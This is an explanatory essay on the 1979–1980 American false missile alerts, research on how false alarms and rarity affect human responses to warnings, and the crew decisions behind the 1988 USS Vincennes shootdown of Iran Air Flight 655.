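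In November 1979, the displays showed hundreds of missiles, but Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert status of any American nuclear forces. On 3 June 1980, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start engines when a display showed 200 missiles. The difference is hard to explain. SAC's officers may have noticed the anomalies in November before they acted, or SAC may have adopted its standing order to alert the bombers on any indication only after November.

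### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June 1980

The next false data came from a failing chip in the device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. The chip randomly replaced some zeros in those messages with 2s. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the one at the alternate Pentagon command post briefly showed 9,000. Officers recognised an anomaly and took no alert action, as Brown reported to Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD began a technical investigation.

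The fault returned six days later and lasted much longer. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed a false missile, and NORAD's crew could not see what their system was sending to everyone else. The crews' displays therefore showed different information when they first spoke to one another.

Hart and Goldwater put the start at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time. Budura's NORAD chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) has it a minute earlier. The table follows a 2023 reconstruction by Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, who combined these and other records on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

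| Time | False data on the displays | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sounded the klaxon, and bomber and tanker crews ran to their aircraft and started engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported all clear, with no detection by any sensor |
| 2:29 | SAC: display clear | SAC told crews to shut down engines and stay in the aircraft |
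| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs, apparently from BMEWS | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 ICBMs that had already landed | The Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
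| 2:54 | | NORAD issued its formal assessment that there was no attack |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended, and SAC ended its own alert a minute later |

Some entries are less certain than others. Only the senators mention SAC's first telephone call to NORAD. Podvig inferred the time of the engine shutdown from an order that NORAD's chronology lists at 2:29, and Brown's memorandum does not mention the shutdown.

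Two minutes after the shutdown, if it did come at 2:29, SAC's display showed ten times as many missiles as before, but no account mentions crews starting their engines again. The standing order covered any indication of attack, so someone at SAC had apparently decided by then not to trust the display. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had been aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false. In a later memorandum, he wrote that they took two to three minutes to realize this. Both claims could be true if the officers suspected an error at once and became sure after talking to NORAD, though Brown had an interest in making them look quick.

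The Strategic Air Command (SAC) crew started engines while doubting the warning, so their action is poor evidence of what they believed. SAC designed this step to be taken on ambiguous data. An evaluator who scored only the action would have recorded an overreaction, even though the crew's assessment was a correct rejection.

The Threat Assessment Conference is harder to understand. By 2:49, NORAD had told the others at least twice that there was nothing there, and Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts already regarded the data as invalid. The senators said the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Brown wrote that the Pentagon asked for a NORAD assessment when it raised the level of the call. NORAD's chronology lists an unexplained attempt to duplicate the situation at this point.

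The higher-level conference led to unnecessary actions. Pacific Command launched its airborne command post in response to the conference, eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the information false, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours. Involving more people in the assessment also created more chances for error. At 2:53, Atlantic Command reported signs of submarine missiles, although no sensor had detected any.

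### What exposed the error

Air Force officers gave the Senate investigators three reasons for rejecting the data: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts' displays did not match one another.

The lack of sensor detections was the strongest evidence of a false alarm because the supposed attack was so large. A satellite that is working normally may miss one missile that burns briefly under cloud, but it is very unlikely to miss 2,020. The boards at the command posts displayed sensor detections alongside the computers' output, so an officer could see the mismatch without calling anyone. SAC did not receive BMEWS data directly, so it could not check the supposed BMEWS detections against the radars, but the satellite data it received directly showed no launches.

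The timing was also wrong. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) sets out a launch schedule for a Russian attack in which BMEWS detects ICBMs ten to fifteen minutes after launch. If the 2,020 missiles at 2:31 had been real, they would have left their silos between about 2:16 and 2:21, and satellites would have reported them first. The Pentagon's report that 220 missiles had already landed was even less plausible, because the command posts were still talking to one another.

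NORAD was supposed to send every post the same message, so if SAC's displays showed 2,020 ICBMs and the Pentagon's showed none, the error had to be somewhere between NORAD's computers and the screens. But an officer at SAC could discover this only by asking what the other posts saw, and the formal conference began fourteen minutes after the first false missiles appeared.

The crews had all of these clues because the faulty chip produced inconsistent and implausible warnings. If it had sent every post the same two missiles, minutes apart and on plausible tracks, the only sign of a false alarm would have been that the sensors showed no missiles. A faulty sensor would have removed even that sign. The alarm almost seven months earlier came from a simulated attack, which presumably had a realistic pattern, and the crews relied on the sensors then too. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes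 officers going back to the raw satellite data and checking with the radar sites. Comparing the processed display with the underlying sensor data worked in both incidents, while the other clues depended on the kind of fault.

### Engines again on 6 June

After the alert of 3 June, NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error and returned its computers to that night's configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's 6 and the alternate command post's 2,020. The trap did not identify the error in time. Two minutes later SAC sounded the klaxon again and its crews started their engines.

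They did so because the standing order had not changed and made no exception for an indication that resembled one from three days earlier. The records do not show whether SAC's officer knew that NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Podvig suspects that at least the operators at NORAD knew.

The rest of the response was much faster than before.

| Minutes after the first false display | 3 June | 6 June |
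|---|---|---|
| SAC sounded the klaxon | 2 | 2 |
| The Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference | 14 | 2 |
| NORAD issued its formal assessment | 29 | 3.5 |
| The last conference ended | 32 | 4 |
| SAC ended its alert | 33 | 17 |

People had learned from the first incident, and they may also have had better equipment. By 7 June, all the command centres kept voice circuits open continuously so that they could identify false displays quickly. The National Security Archive's summary of a Pentagon fact sheet dates the open line between SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon only to some time after the 3 June incident, so it may not have been working on the 6th. The Pentagon also stopped at a Missile Display Conference this time, which kept the airborne command posts from being involved. But this was the same fault three days later, so the crews' quick recognition of it is weak evidence of how they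 would have handled a new one.

SAC responded identically in the first two minutes on both days. Its alert lasted thirteen minutes longer than the conference. The false displays stopped fourteen minutes after the start, and SAC stood its crews down three minutes later. Its officers therefore seem to have waited for the screen to clear, even though NORAD had already rejected what it showed.

The case for starting engines was much weaker on 6 June than on 3 June. NORAD estimated two or three equipment errors a year, or about one every 146 days. Suppose that by 6 June, with a known fault and the computers set up to reproduce it, a false display was likely about every four days. A false display would then have been about 36 times as likely on a given day as in an ordinary year, while an attack was no more likely than before. With the assumed one-in-a-million daily chance of attack, starting engines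 on the display alone would make sense in an ordinary year if losing the bombers were at least about 7,000 times as bad as starting engines unnecessarily. On 6 June, the loss would have had to be at least about 250,000 times as bad.

Even that might be a fair estimate of what losing the bomber force would mean. The stronger objection to starting the engines is that SAC could have taken a few seconds to check a second display, fed directly by the satellites and Pave Paws. Ignoring NORAD's display because it had recently been wrong would have been dangerous, since a real attack could have appeared there. Checking it against the direct data would have reduced the false alarms with little risk of missing an attack.

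### Did the crews pass?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war and concluded that, although the equipment produced false information, "the human part correctly evaluated it". They also defended starting aircraft engines as prudent. The evidence supports them on the most important decision, since nobody took a step toward launching a weapon on either day.

The senators were less comfortable with what came next on 3 June, noting "an air of confusion" after the crews had decided the data was false. They asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray and erroneous data. Officers tracing a computer fault may discount a genuine report as more of the same. Podvig interprets the senators' concern as a fear that an enemy could try to cause such confusion. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether training gave controllers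 the right balance between checklists and sound judgement, but they did not answer the question. Their recommendations dealt with management and buying computers.

A real launch could also have coincided with a false alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* raises this possibility and gives a rate of 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year in the early 1980s. At 55 a year, spread evenly, the chance of one during a 33-minute alert is about one in 290. Such a coincidence was unlikely, but it would have removed the crews' best evidence that the alert was false, which was that satellites had detected nothing. The crews would have had to notice that one launch did not account for 2,020 missiles, and to decide within a few minutes where that one was going.

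A test launch could look threatening. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one of four missiles the Soviet Union launched near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 had a threat fan that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That launch led to a Threat Assessment Conference even though there was no false data in the system.

Podvig draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same events. He argues that the operators gave a great deal of weight to a display of random numbers even though they had satellite and radar data showing no attack. He sees no good reason for a Missile Display Conference on 3 or 6 June, or for the Threat Assessment Conference on 3 June, and he calls the senators' explanation of the Threat Assessment Conference "way too generous". He would have expected somebody to think before sounding the klaxon on 6 June. In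 his view, the checklist prevails too easily, and having a person in the loop guarantees very little. He suggests that an explicit option to distrust the display might have helped, because the operators did not feel free to invent one.

His objection to the Missile Display Conferences is the weakest part of his argument. Crews held these conferences several times a day, and the calls let them find out when their displays disagreed. On 3 June the Pentagon arguably convened one too late. His objection to the Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in senior officers and sent an aircraft up after the facts were known, is stronger. His objection to the engine start on 3 June falls between these two in strength. The engine start followed a procedure, but that procedure allowed for doubtful evidence, and whoever wrote it had already weighed the drawbacks.

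Crews did not always follow procedure. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a decaying rocket body for a submarine-launched missile and reported with high confidence that it would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer technically should have called a more urgent conference, which would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. (SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) The officers considered it but held the lower-level conference instead. They turned out to be right, but their decision was riskier than rejecting random numbers in June 1980, because if the missile had been real, officials would have lost some of the few minutes they had to respond.

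Podvig argues that an organisation's assumptions shape its officers' judgement. If it assumes that the Soviet Union may attack at any minute, it will write its checklists with that in mind, and its officers will interpret ambiguous data the same way. Blair's recollection of serving as a missile launch officer gives this some support. During an alert in 1973, he and his crewmate received an order to prepare their missiles for firing. Hundreds of hours in simulators, where a launch order always came, had conditioned them to expect one that night. This is one man's recollection, and launch crews had a different job from warning crews, but it illustrates how practice can shape expectations as well as skills. Podvig contrasts the American operators with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five missiles to be false.

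Podvig also imagines an assessment from a sophisticated AI system in place of the numbers of June 1980. SAC's call to NORAD helped because NORAD had separate access to the data. He argues that the same call may not settle anything if the people answering it do not know how the system produced its assessment.

### The new instruction at SAC

A new instruction normally required SAC's duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. Budura's July 1980 paper describes a stricter version, under which SAC would not move its forces to a higher posture until NORAD declared medium or high confidence in the warning, or until data arrived directly from the satellites or, in some circumstances, from Pave Paws.

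Under this rule, SAC could start engines on either NORAD's considered judgement or a direct detection, but no longer on the numbers on NORAD's display alone. Had it applied on 3 and 6 June, the bomber crews would have stayed where they were, because SAC had neither. In a real attack, the satellites should have detected the launches within about a minute and sent the data straight to SAC, so the duty officer would have lost only the time it takes to look at another screen. The rule made SAC more sceptical, and it also made the duty officer use evidence that he already had but that the old order had let him ignore.

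The rule could still fail in two ways. A false satellite detection would satisfy it, although that may be an acceptable error for starting engines. The more serious failure would be if the direct lines were down, because SAC would then depend on NORAD's assessment. On 3 June the formal assessment took 29 minutes, about as long as an ICBM takes to arrive, and a submarine-launched missile would have landed well before then. On 6 June it took three and a half minutes, and with the lines down the rule would be safe only if NORAD's crew were that fast again.

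The other corrections were mostly technical. NORAD stopped testing its lines with messages formatted like attack warnings, added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and installed monitors that sounded an alarm whenever a real warning message went out. The appendix to the Senate report lists twenty analyses and projects, from an audit of more than 3,000 wires to a new test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain. One, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, dealt with procedures and how operators and the computer system worked together, but none dealt with crew training.

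Some officials were already worried about complacency. After the November alert, the Soviet affairs specialist Marshall Shulman complained in a State Department (1979) memorandum that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency" about handling them. He was criticising the government's attitude and gave no evidence that duty officers had become careless. In his memorandum of 7 June, Brown praised the human safeguards but told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one.

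## How frequent false alarms weaken the response to real ones

Brown feared that people who had heard many false alarms would ignore a real one. Psychologists call a slower or weaker response after many false alarms the cry-wolf effect. It is easily confused with other reasons for missing an attack, because attention also fades during a long watch and people overlook things they seldom see. Both of those problems come from the rarity of attacks, so a system that never gave a false alarm would still have them. False alarms add to them because people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved true, and they may come to distrust the whole system, even when it gives no alarm.

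### Attention fades during a watch

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators. He built a laboratory version of their task, now called the Mackworth clock. A black pointer moved around a large dial in small jumps, about one a second. Around 12 times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, and the observer had to press a button. Sessions typically lasted two hours.

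In Mackworth's clock test, only about one pointer jump in 150 was a signal. Observers detected noticeably fewer signals after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that radar operators lost 10 to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes, and the air force made operators' watches much shorter.

His experiments apply better to a person watching a raw radar screen than to the crews of 1979. By then computers picked out possible launches, and the crew's main job was to judge them. A tired officer might still be slow to notice a new number on a display, though NORAD's new alarm monitors made that less likely after June 1980.

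### Rare targets are easy to overlook

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. When half of the pictures contained a tool, observers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% contained one, they missed 30%, an increase known as the prevalence effect. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare, so they probably gave up the search sooner. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage, observers missed 46% of rare targets.

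A lapse of attention is a less obvious explanation here than it was for Mackworth's observers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments vanish quickly, whereas a radiologist's image stays on screen until the radiologist moves on.

Part of the effect may be a reasonable response to rarity. On the made-up display, an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible misses about 7% of attacks when half of all events are attacks. If only 1% are attacks, the best threshold rises from 1.5 to about 3.0, and the observer misses about half of them. Wolfe's observers missed fewer than that. They viewed different pictures, so the match at 7% may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a high miss rate does not prove carelessness. The high threshold is a mistake only when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it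 does in an airport or a warning centre.

Observers also miss targets they have seen because they respond too quickly. When experimenters let them correct their last answer, they often caught their own mistakes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of searches, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets. If that is right, the prevalence effect and Mackworth's result have a common cause.

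Misses become even more common for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a game that simulates airport screening. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

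Experience does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. The effect should not matter much in a large attack, because operators would not need to search a display to notice 2,020 missiles. It matters more for an operator at a sensor site who must pick out one doubtful track among many harmless objects.

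### People respond about as often as an alarm has been right

Once an alarm sounds, the watcher must decide whether to act. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how people make that choice when some alarms are false. About 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true, so if 80% of alarms were true, they would respond to about 80% of all alarms. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

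Probability matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they prove true, feels sensible but makes poor use of that information. Suppose 80% of alarms are true and a person has no other evidence about any of them. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 80% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 80% is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Matching, or responding to alarms only as often as they prove true, is more dangerous when few alarms are true. If 5% are true, a crew that matches ignores 95% of the real ones. That may be acceptable if missing a real alarm and responding to a false one are equally bad, but if a miss is 100 times as bad, the crew should respond to every alarm.

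Writers on the cry-wolf effect often cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz for the idea that operators will ignore a system that gives too many false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a report on driving experiments, also cites him but describes mixed evidence. Some simulator studies found that drivers complied less with collision warnings that were often false, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Drivers in the report's own experiments ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low, so reliability cannot have been the only influence on them.

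### False alarms and misses do different damage

An unreliable alarm can also change what people do while it is silent. Meyer, whose theory most later experiments have tested, distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is staying at ease when there is none. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its value left a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. A quarter of them had no help. The others had an aid that spoke the word "one" when it detected a failure. For one group the aid was perfect, for another it gave many false alarms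 but never missed a failure, and for the last it missed most failures but never gave a false alarm. The experimenters told the participants which kind of error to expect.

Each participant did 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure. The sensitivity figure (d′) in the table measures how well a person tells failures from normal readings. It is the distance between the two bell curves, which was 3 on the made-up display.

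| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms, false alarms and misses by the aid | None | 40, 0, 0 | 40, 32, 0 | 8, 0, 32 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure after a true alarm | No alarms | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance, but misses did not. People whose aid missed most failures agreed with every alarm it gave and responded as fast as people with a perfect aid. People whose aid gave false alarms agreed with 93% of the true alarms but took more than four times as long to respond, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms and detected failures less accurately than people with no aid.

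False alarms also reduced reliance, which the simple theory did not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent and concentrated on steering. But even in the first seconds of a trial, before any alarm, they steered worse than people with the perfect aid, so they were apparently still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggested that people notice a false alarm at once but may never learn of a miss. A few dozen obvious errors may have convinced users that the aid was bad at everything. Rice and McCarley reported the same asymmetry in 2011.

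A warning crew would probably respond more slowly too, but not necessarily by the same amount. Each group had only eight people, failures occurred in half of the trials, and the delay was little more than a second. The delay also came from checking, and a duty officer is supposed to check the sensors before believing a display. False alarms would do harm if they made him skip the check or dismiss what it showed.

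### Air traffic controllers show little sign of the effect

US air traffic control computers give a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Many of these alerts are false. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts.

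Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used radar tracks surrounding 495 conflict alerts to determine which alerts were true and how controllers responded. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. A cry-wolf effect would make controllers at the centres with the most false alerts slower to respond to true ones, or less likely to respond at all. Those controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, and it found no delay in responding to true ones. In many cases, controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

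This is stronger evidence than counts of unanswered alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* had found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of the alerts were very brief, and ignoring an alert that is about to clear by itself may be good judgement. The 2009 study is limited because controllers at every centre had plenty of true alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a more extreme case in West African airspace, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. It raises the reasonable concern that a cry-wolf effect might follow, but does not measure one.

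### Hospitals and cyber-defence centres have too many alarms to answer

People who hear many alarms, most of them unimportant, become less responsive to alarms in general. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospital staff are the best-known example. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* cites a children's hospital with 5,300 alarms a day, or one every 16 seconds. Of these, 95% were false, leaving about 265 real alarms a day.

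These counts measure the alarm load, but not how many real alarms staff missed because of it. Slow responses can also have other causes. *Critical Care Nurses' Practices in Clinical Alarm Management* distinguishes alarm fatigue from problems such as understaffing, because a nurse with too many patients may believe an alarm and still arrive late.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews in which clinicians attributed alert fatigue to alerts that came at the wrong moment or were irrelevant to their work. One clinician reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them, a problem that a survey asking only about fatigue would have missed.

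A cyber-defence centre, where analysts watch a company's or government's networks for intruders, is closer to missile warning in how rare attacks are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. One of the survey's measures of fatigue is the share of alerts that nobody investigates. A missile-warning crew would probably do well on that measure, because it has few enough possible threats to investigate each one.

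### Sirens and shelters

The closest field evidence on how people respond to alarms that could mean death comes from public warnings. *AWARE* (2025), a paper on delivering emergency warnings without an internet connection, summarises research linking false tornado alarms to less protective action and less trust in later warnings. This link does not establish that false alarms are the cause, since places with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

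Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. Using location data from 17 million mobile devices, they compared how far people moved in the ten minutes before an alert and the half hour after it. At first, people moved sharply when an alert came, but by July to September the response was much weaker.

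The researchers tried to rule out harmless explanations. If people had switched to nearby basements, their phones should have recorded a drop in altitude after an alert, but by the later months that drop had almost disappeared as well. If people had started sheltering inside their homes, those who were away from home should have kept moving as before, but they did not.

Van Dijcke and colleagues then tested whether people had learned to distrust the alerts by grouping alerts according to how many recent ones in the same area had been false. The response declined about as much where false alarms were few as where they were many, but it declined more where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert. The researchers therefore attributed the decline to fatigue rather than a reasoned loss of trust. They estimated that the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35 to 45% of the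 number recorded, and that 8 to 15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

The test does not fully rule out learned distrust. Residents may judge alerts by what happens across the whole country, or over months rather than the two weeks used in the main test. Some may have decided, perhaps correctly, that their own city had become safer. The response was much weaker far from the front line. It was about 50% stronger than usual on days when the government also issued nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence, so people were still willing to shelter when they had another reason to believe a warning.

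Reports from 2026 suggest that the decline has lasted. According to BB.lv's *In Ukraine, mobile alerts are rarely used* (2026), only a few people in Kharkiv and Kyiv react to sirens. The Kyiv Post describes residents checking channels on the messaging service Telegram for details of a threat before deciding whether to shelter. Most alerts in Kyiv do not end in an attack, so checking first may be a sensible way to avoid needless hours in a shelter, but it delays people if a missile is close.

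Israelis seem to have kept responding under a heavy load of alerts. Ynet's *Want to take a shower?* reports more than 13,000 sirens nationwide on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation "Roaring Lion"* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people later in March and found that 66% always went to a protected space when a siren sounded and another 16% usually did. Those who did not always go most often cited low motivation and a belief that the risk was small. People with a protected room in their flat or on their floor were more likely to go, so convenience also mattered.

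The survey relies on self-reports and has no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot show whether the response had fallen. An Israeli military official told The Media Line in *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* that there was no clear sign of a significant decline. She has an interest in saying so, but her explanation is plausible. She said the military had reduced the areas it warned, partly to keep people's trust, and that people took more care after a hit nearby.

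### Why the results differ

The proportion of false alarms cannot explain the differences by itself. In the gauge experiment, 56% of the error-prone aid's alarms were true, compared with 55% in the air traffic study, yet only the students responded more slowly to real alarms.

| Setting | Share of alarms that were real | How people could check | Response to real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a hard-to-read gauge | 56% | Read the gauge and work out the limits while steering | More than a second slower |
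| En-route air traffic controllers | 55% | Look at traffic they were already following | No slower |
| Staff at one children's hospital | 5% | Look at the monitor or the patient | Unknown |
| Analysts at one cyber-defence centre | 0.01% | Investigate the alert | Unknown |
| American warning crews, 1979 | None of 78 | Compare displays and call the sensor site | No real attack |

One likely reason for the difference is how much effort it takes to check an alarm. A controller already has the aircraft on a screen, and often knows about a conflict before the computer reports it. The students had to do arithmetic while steering. In the air traffic study, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise, which supports this explanation. Warning crews fall between the controllers and the students. They can compare displays and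 call a sensor site in a few minutes, but their only picture of a missile attack comes from the warning system's own sensors.

Whether a person can see why an alarm was false may also matter. A false conflict alert usually involves two real aircraft whose paths might have crossed, so it shows the controller that the system is following the traffic. A Soviet test launch also involved a real missile, so it gave a crew no reason to distrust the satellite. But when a faulty chip produced random numbers, crews had good reason to distrust the display. The wording of a warning may also help. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that compliance falls most when people take volcano alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that openness about uncertainty can preserve credibility. A harmless launch does not prove a crew wrong for reporting "medium confidence"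 in the way it does for reporting an attack.

The burden of responding also matters. A resident of Kyiv who goes to a shelter at every siren loses sleep and working time and, on most nights, sees no benefit, whereas a warning officer answers alarms during a paid shift. Bomber crews had to run to their aircraft, so they had more reason to resent false alarms than the officers who sounded the klaxon.

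### What a warning crew should expect

The crews of 1979 seem unlikely to have been overloaded with alarms as hospital staff can be, and boredom was a more likely problem. If we assume that five crews shared the duty, each would have dealt with about 16 possible threats that year, or one every 23 days. Even at the early 1980 rate, each crew would also have had only two or three routine conferences a day.

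Learned disbelief is more likely, because no crew had ever seen a real attack. An officer who matched his response to how often alarms had proved real would eventually believe none of them. But experience is a poor guide to how often alarms are real. Even if one alarm in 50 had been real on average, crews would have had about a 5% chance of seeing 147 false ones in a row, as they did between January 1979 and June 1980. A single officer saw only some of those events, so his experience was even weaker evidence. Crews should assign a low probability to an attack mainly because of what they know about the world, rather than their own record of false alarms.

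A crew can doubt alarms without becoming complacent. Suppose that a satellite alarm in quiet times is real once in 216,000 times, as in the earlier worked example, and that checking takes one officer three minutes. For each real attack, officers would spend 648,000 minutes on checks, or 450 days of continuous work by one person. That is very little work to avoid missing a nuclear attack. A good officer can therefore expect every alarm to be false and still check every one. An officer who stops checking, or checks too quickly to notice a second sensor confirming the launch, has become complacent.

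The November 1979 alert is the closest thing to a surprise test of whether frequent false alarms weaken the response. At the average rate, crews would already have judged more than 60 possible threats that year, yet they checked the simulated missiles against the sensors within a minute. This is evidence against the most extreme form of the cry-wolf effect. But the display showed hundreds of missiles, too many for any crew to overlook. The prevalence effect and learned disbelief are more likely to appear with one or two ambiguous tracks, for which an officer could easily find a harmless explanation.

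The much faster response on 6 June 1980 is harder to interpret, because crews could have become faster by learning to recognise the fault or by becoming readier to dismiss warnings.

No public study has measured how often a warning crew would report a real attack after years of false alarms. Extending the laboratory results that far is guesswork, because even the rarest targets in Mitroff and Biggs's data appeared many times across millions of searches, while a crew's live data has never contained an attack. Simulators do contain attacks, but nobody has shown whether an officer's expectations on a night shift follow the simulator, the live record or a mixture of the two. To find out, commanders would have to put simulated attacks on live displays without telling the crews. That happened by accident in November 1979, and aircraft took off in response.

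## How expectation and time pressure make crews overreact

A crew on a quiet watch is more likely to miss an attack than to imagine one, but a crew that expects an attack may read an ambiguous signal as hostile, stop looking for evidence against that reading, and act before checking. The warning crews of 1979 and 1980 mostly avoided this, so the best-documented case comes from a warship whose crew had seven minutes to identify one aircraft. The ship's crew was in a harsher situation than a warning crew because it could fire its own weapons and would have been the target of any real attack.

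### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The cruiser shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded the radar data and the buttons operators pressed.

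The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the American holiday weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American ship, USS Stark, by mistake, and commanders had since told captains that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. Under standing guidance in the Gulf, crews labelled every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone had examined it.

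About three minutes into the flight, an operator saw a momentary reply from a military transponder, a device that answers radar queries with a code. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. Fogarty concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner's track, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away.

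| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,400 feet as the captain decided to fire | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots and rising |
| Transponder | A code in the mode that civil aircraft use | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | Leaving the route to attack |

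The crew had evidence that the contact was not an F-14. One officer jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But Rogers was directing the gun battle, and the large screens in front of him could not show live altitude. He depended on his senior air-warfare officer, who passed on reports of a descent without checking the readout on his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," the air-warfare officer testified. The reports came from an operator who repeated them whenever the voice circuit was free and was shouting by the end.

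USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft during the same few minutes, and her captain judged it harmless. He did so partly because it would not pass close to his ship and gave off no fighter radar signals. Some of his crew took it for an airliner. Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards her, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of expectation and danger.

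Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because his ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was 10 to 12 miles away, close to the range at which he believed his defences would become less effective. By then he had known of the contact for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had heard the first report of a descent at most 30 seconds earlier.

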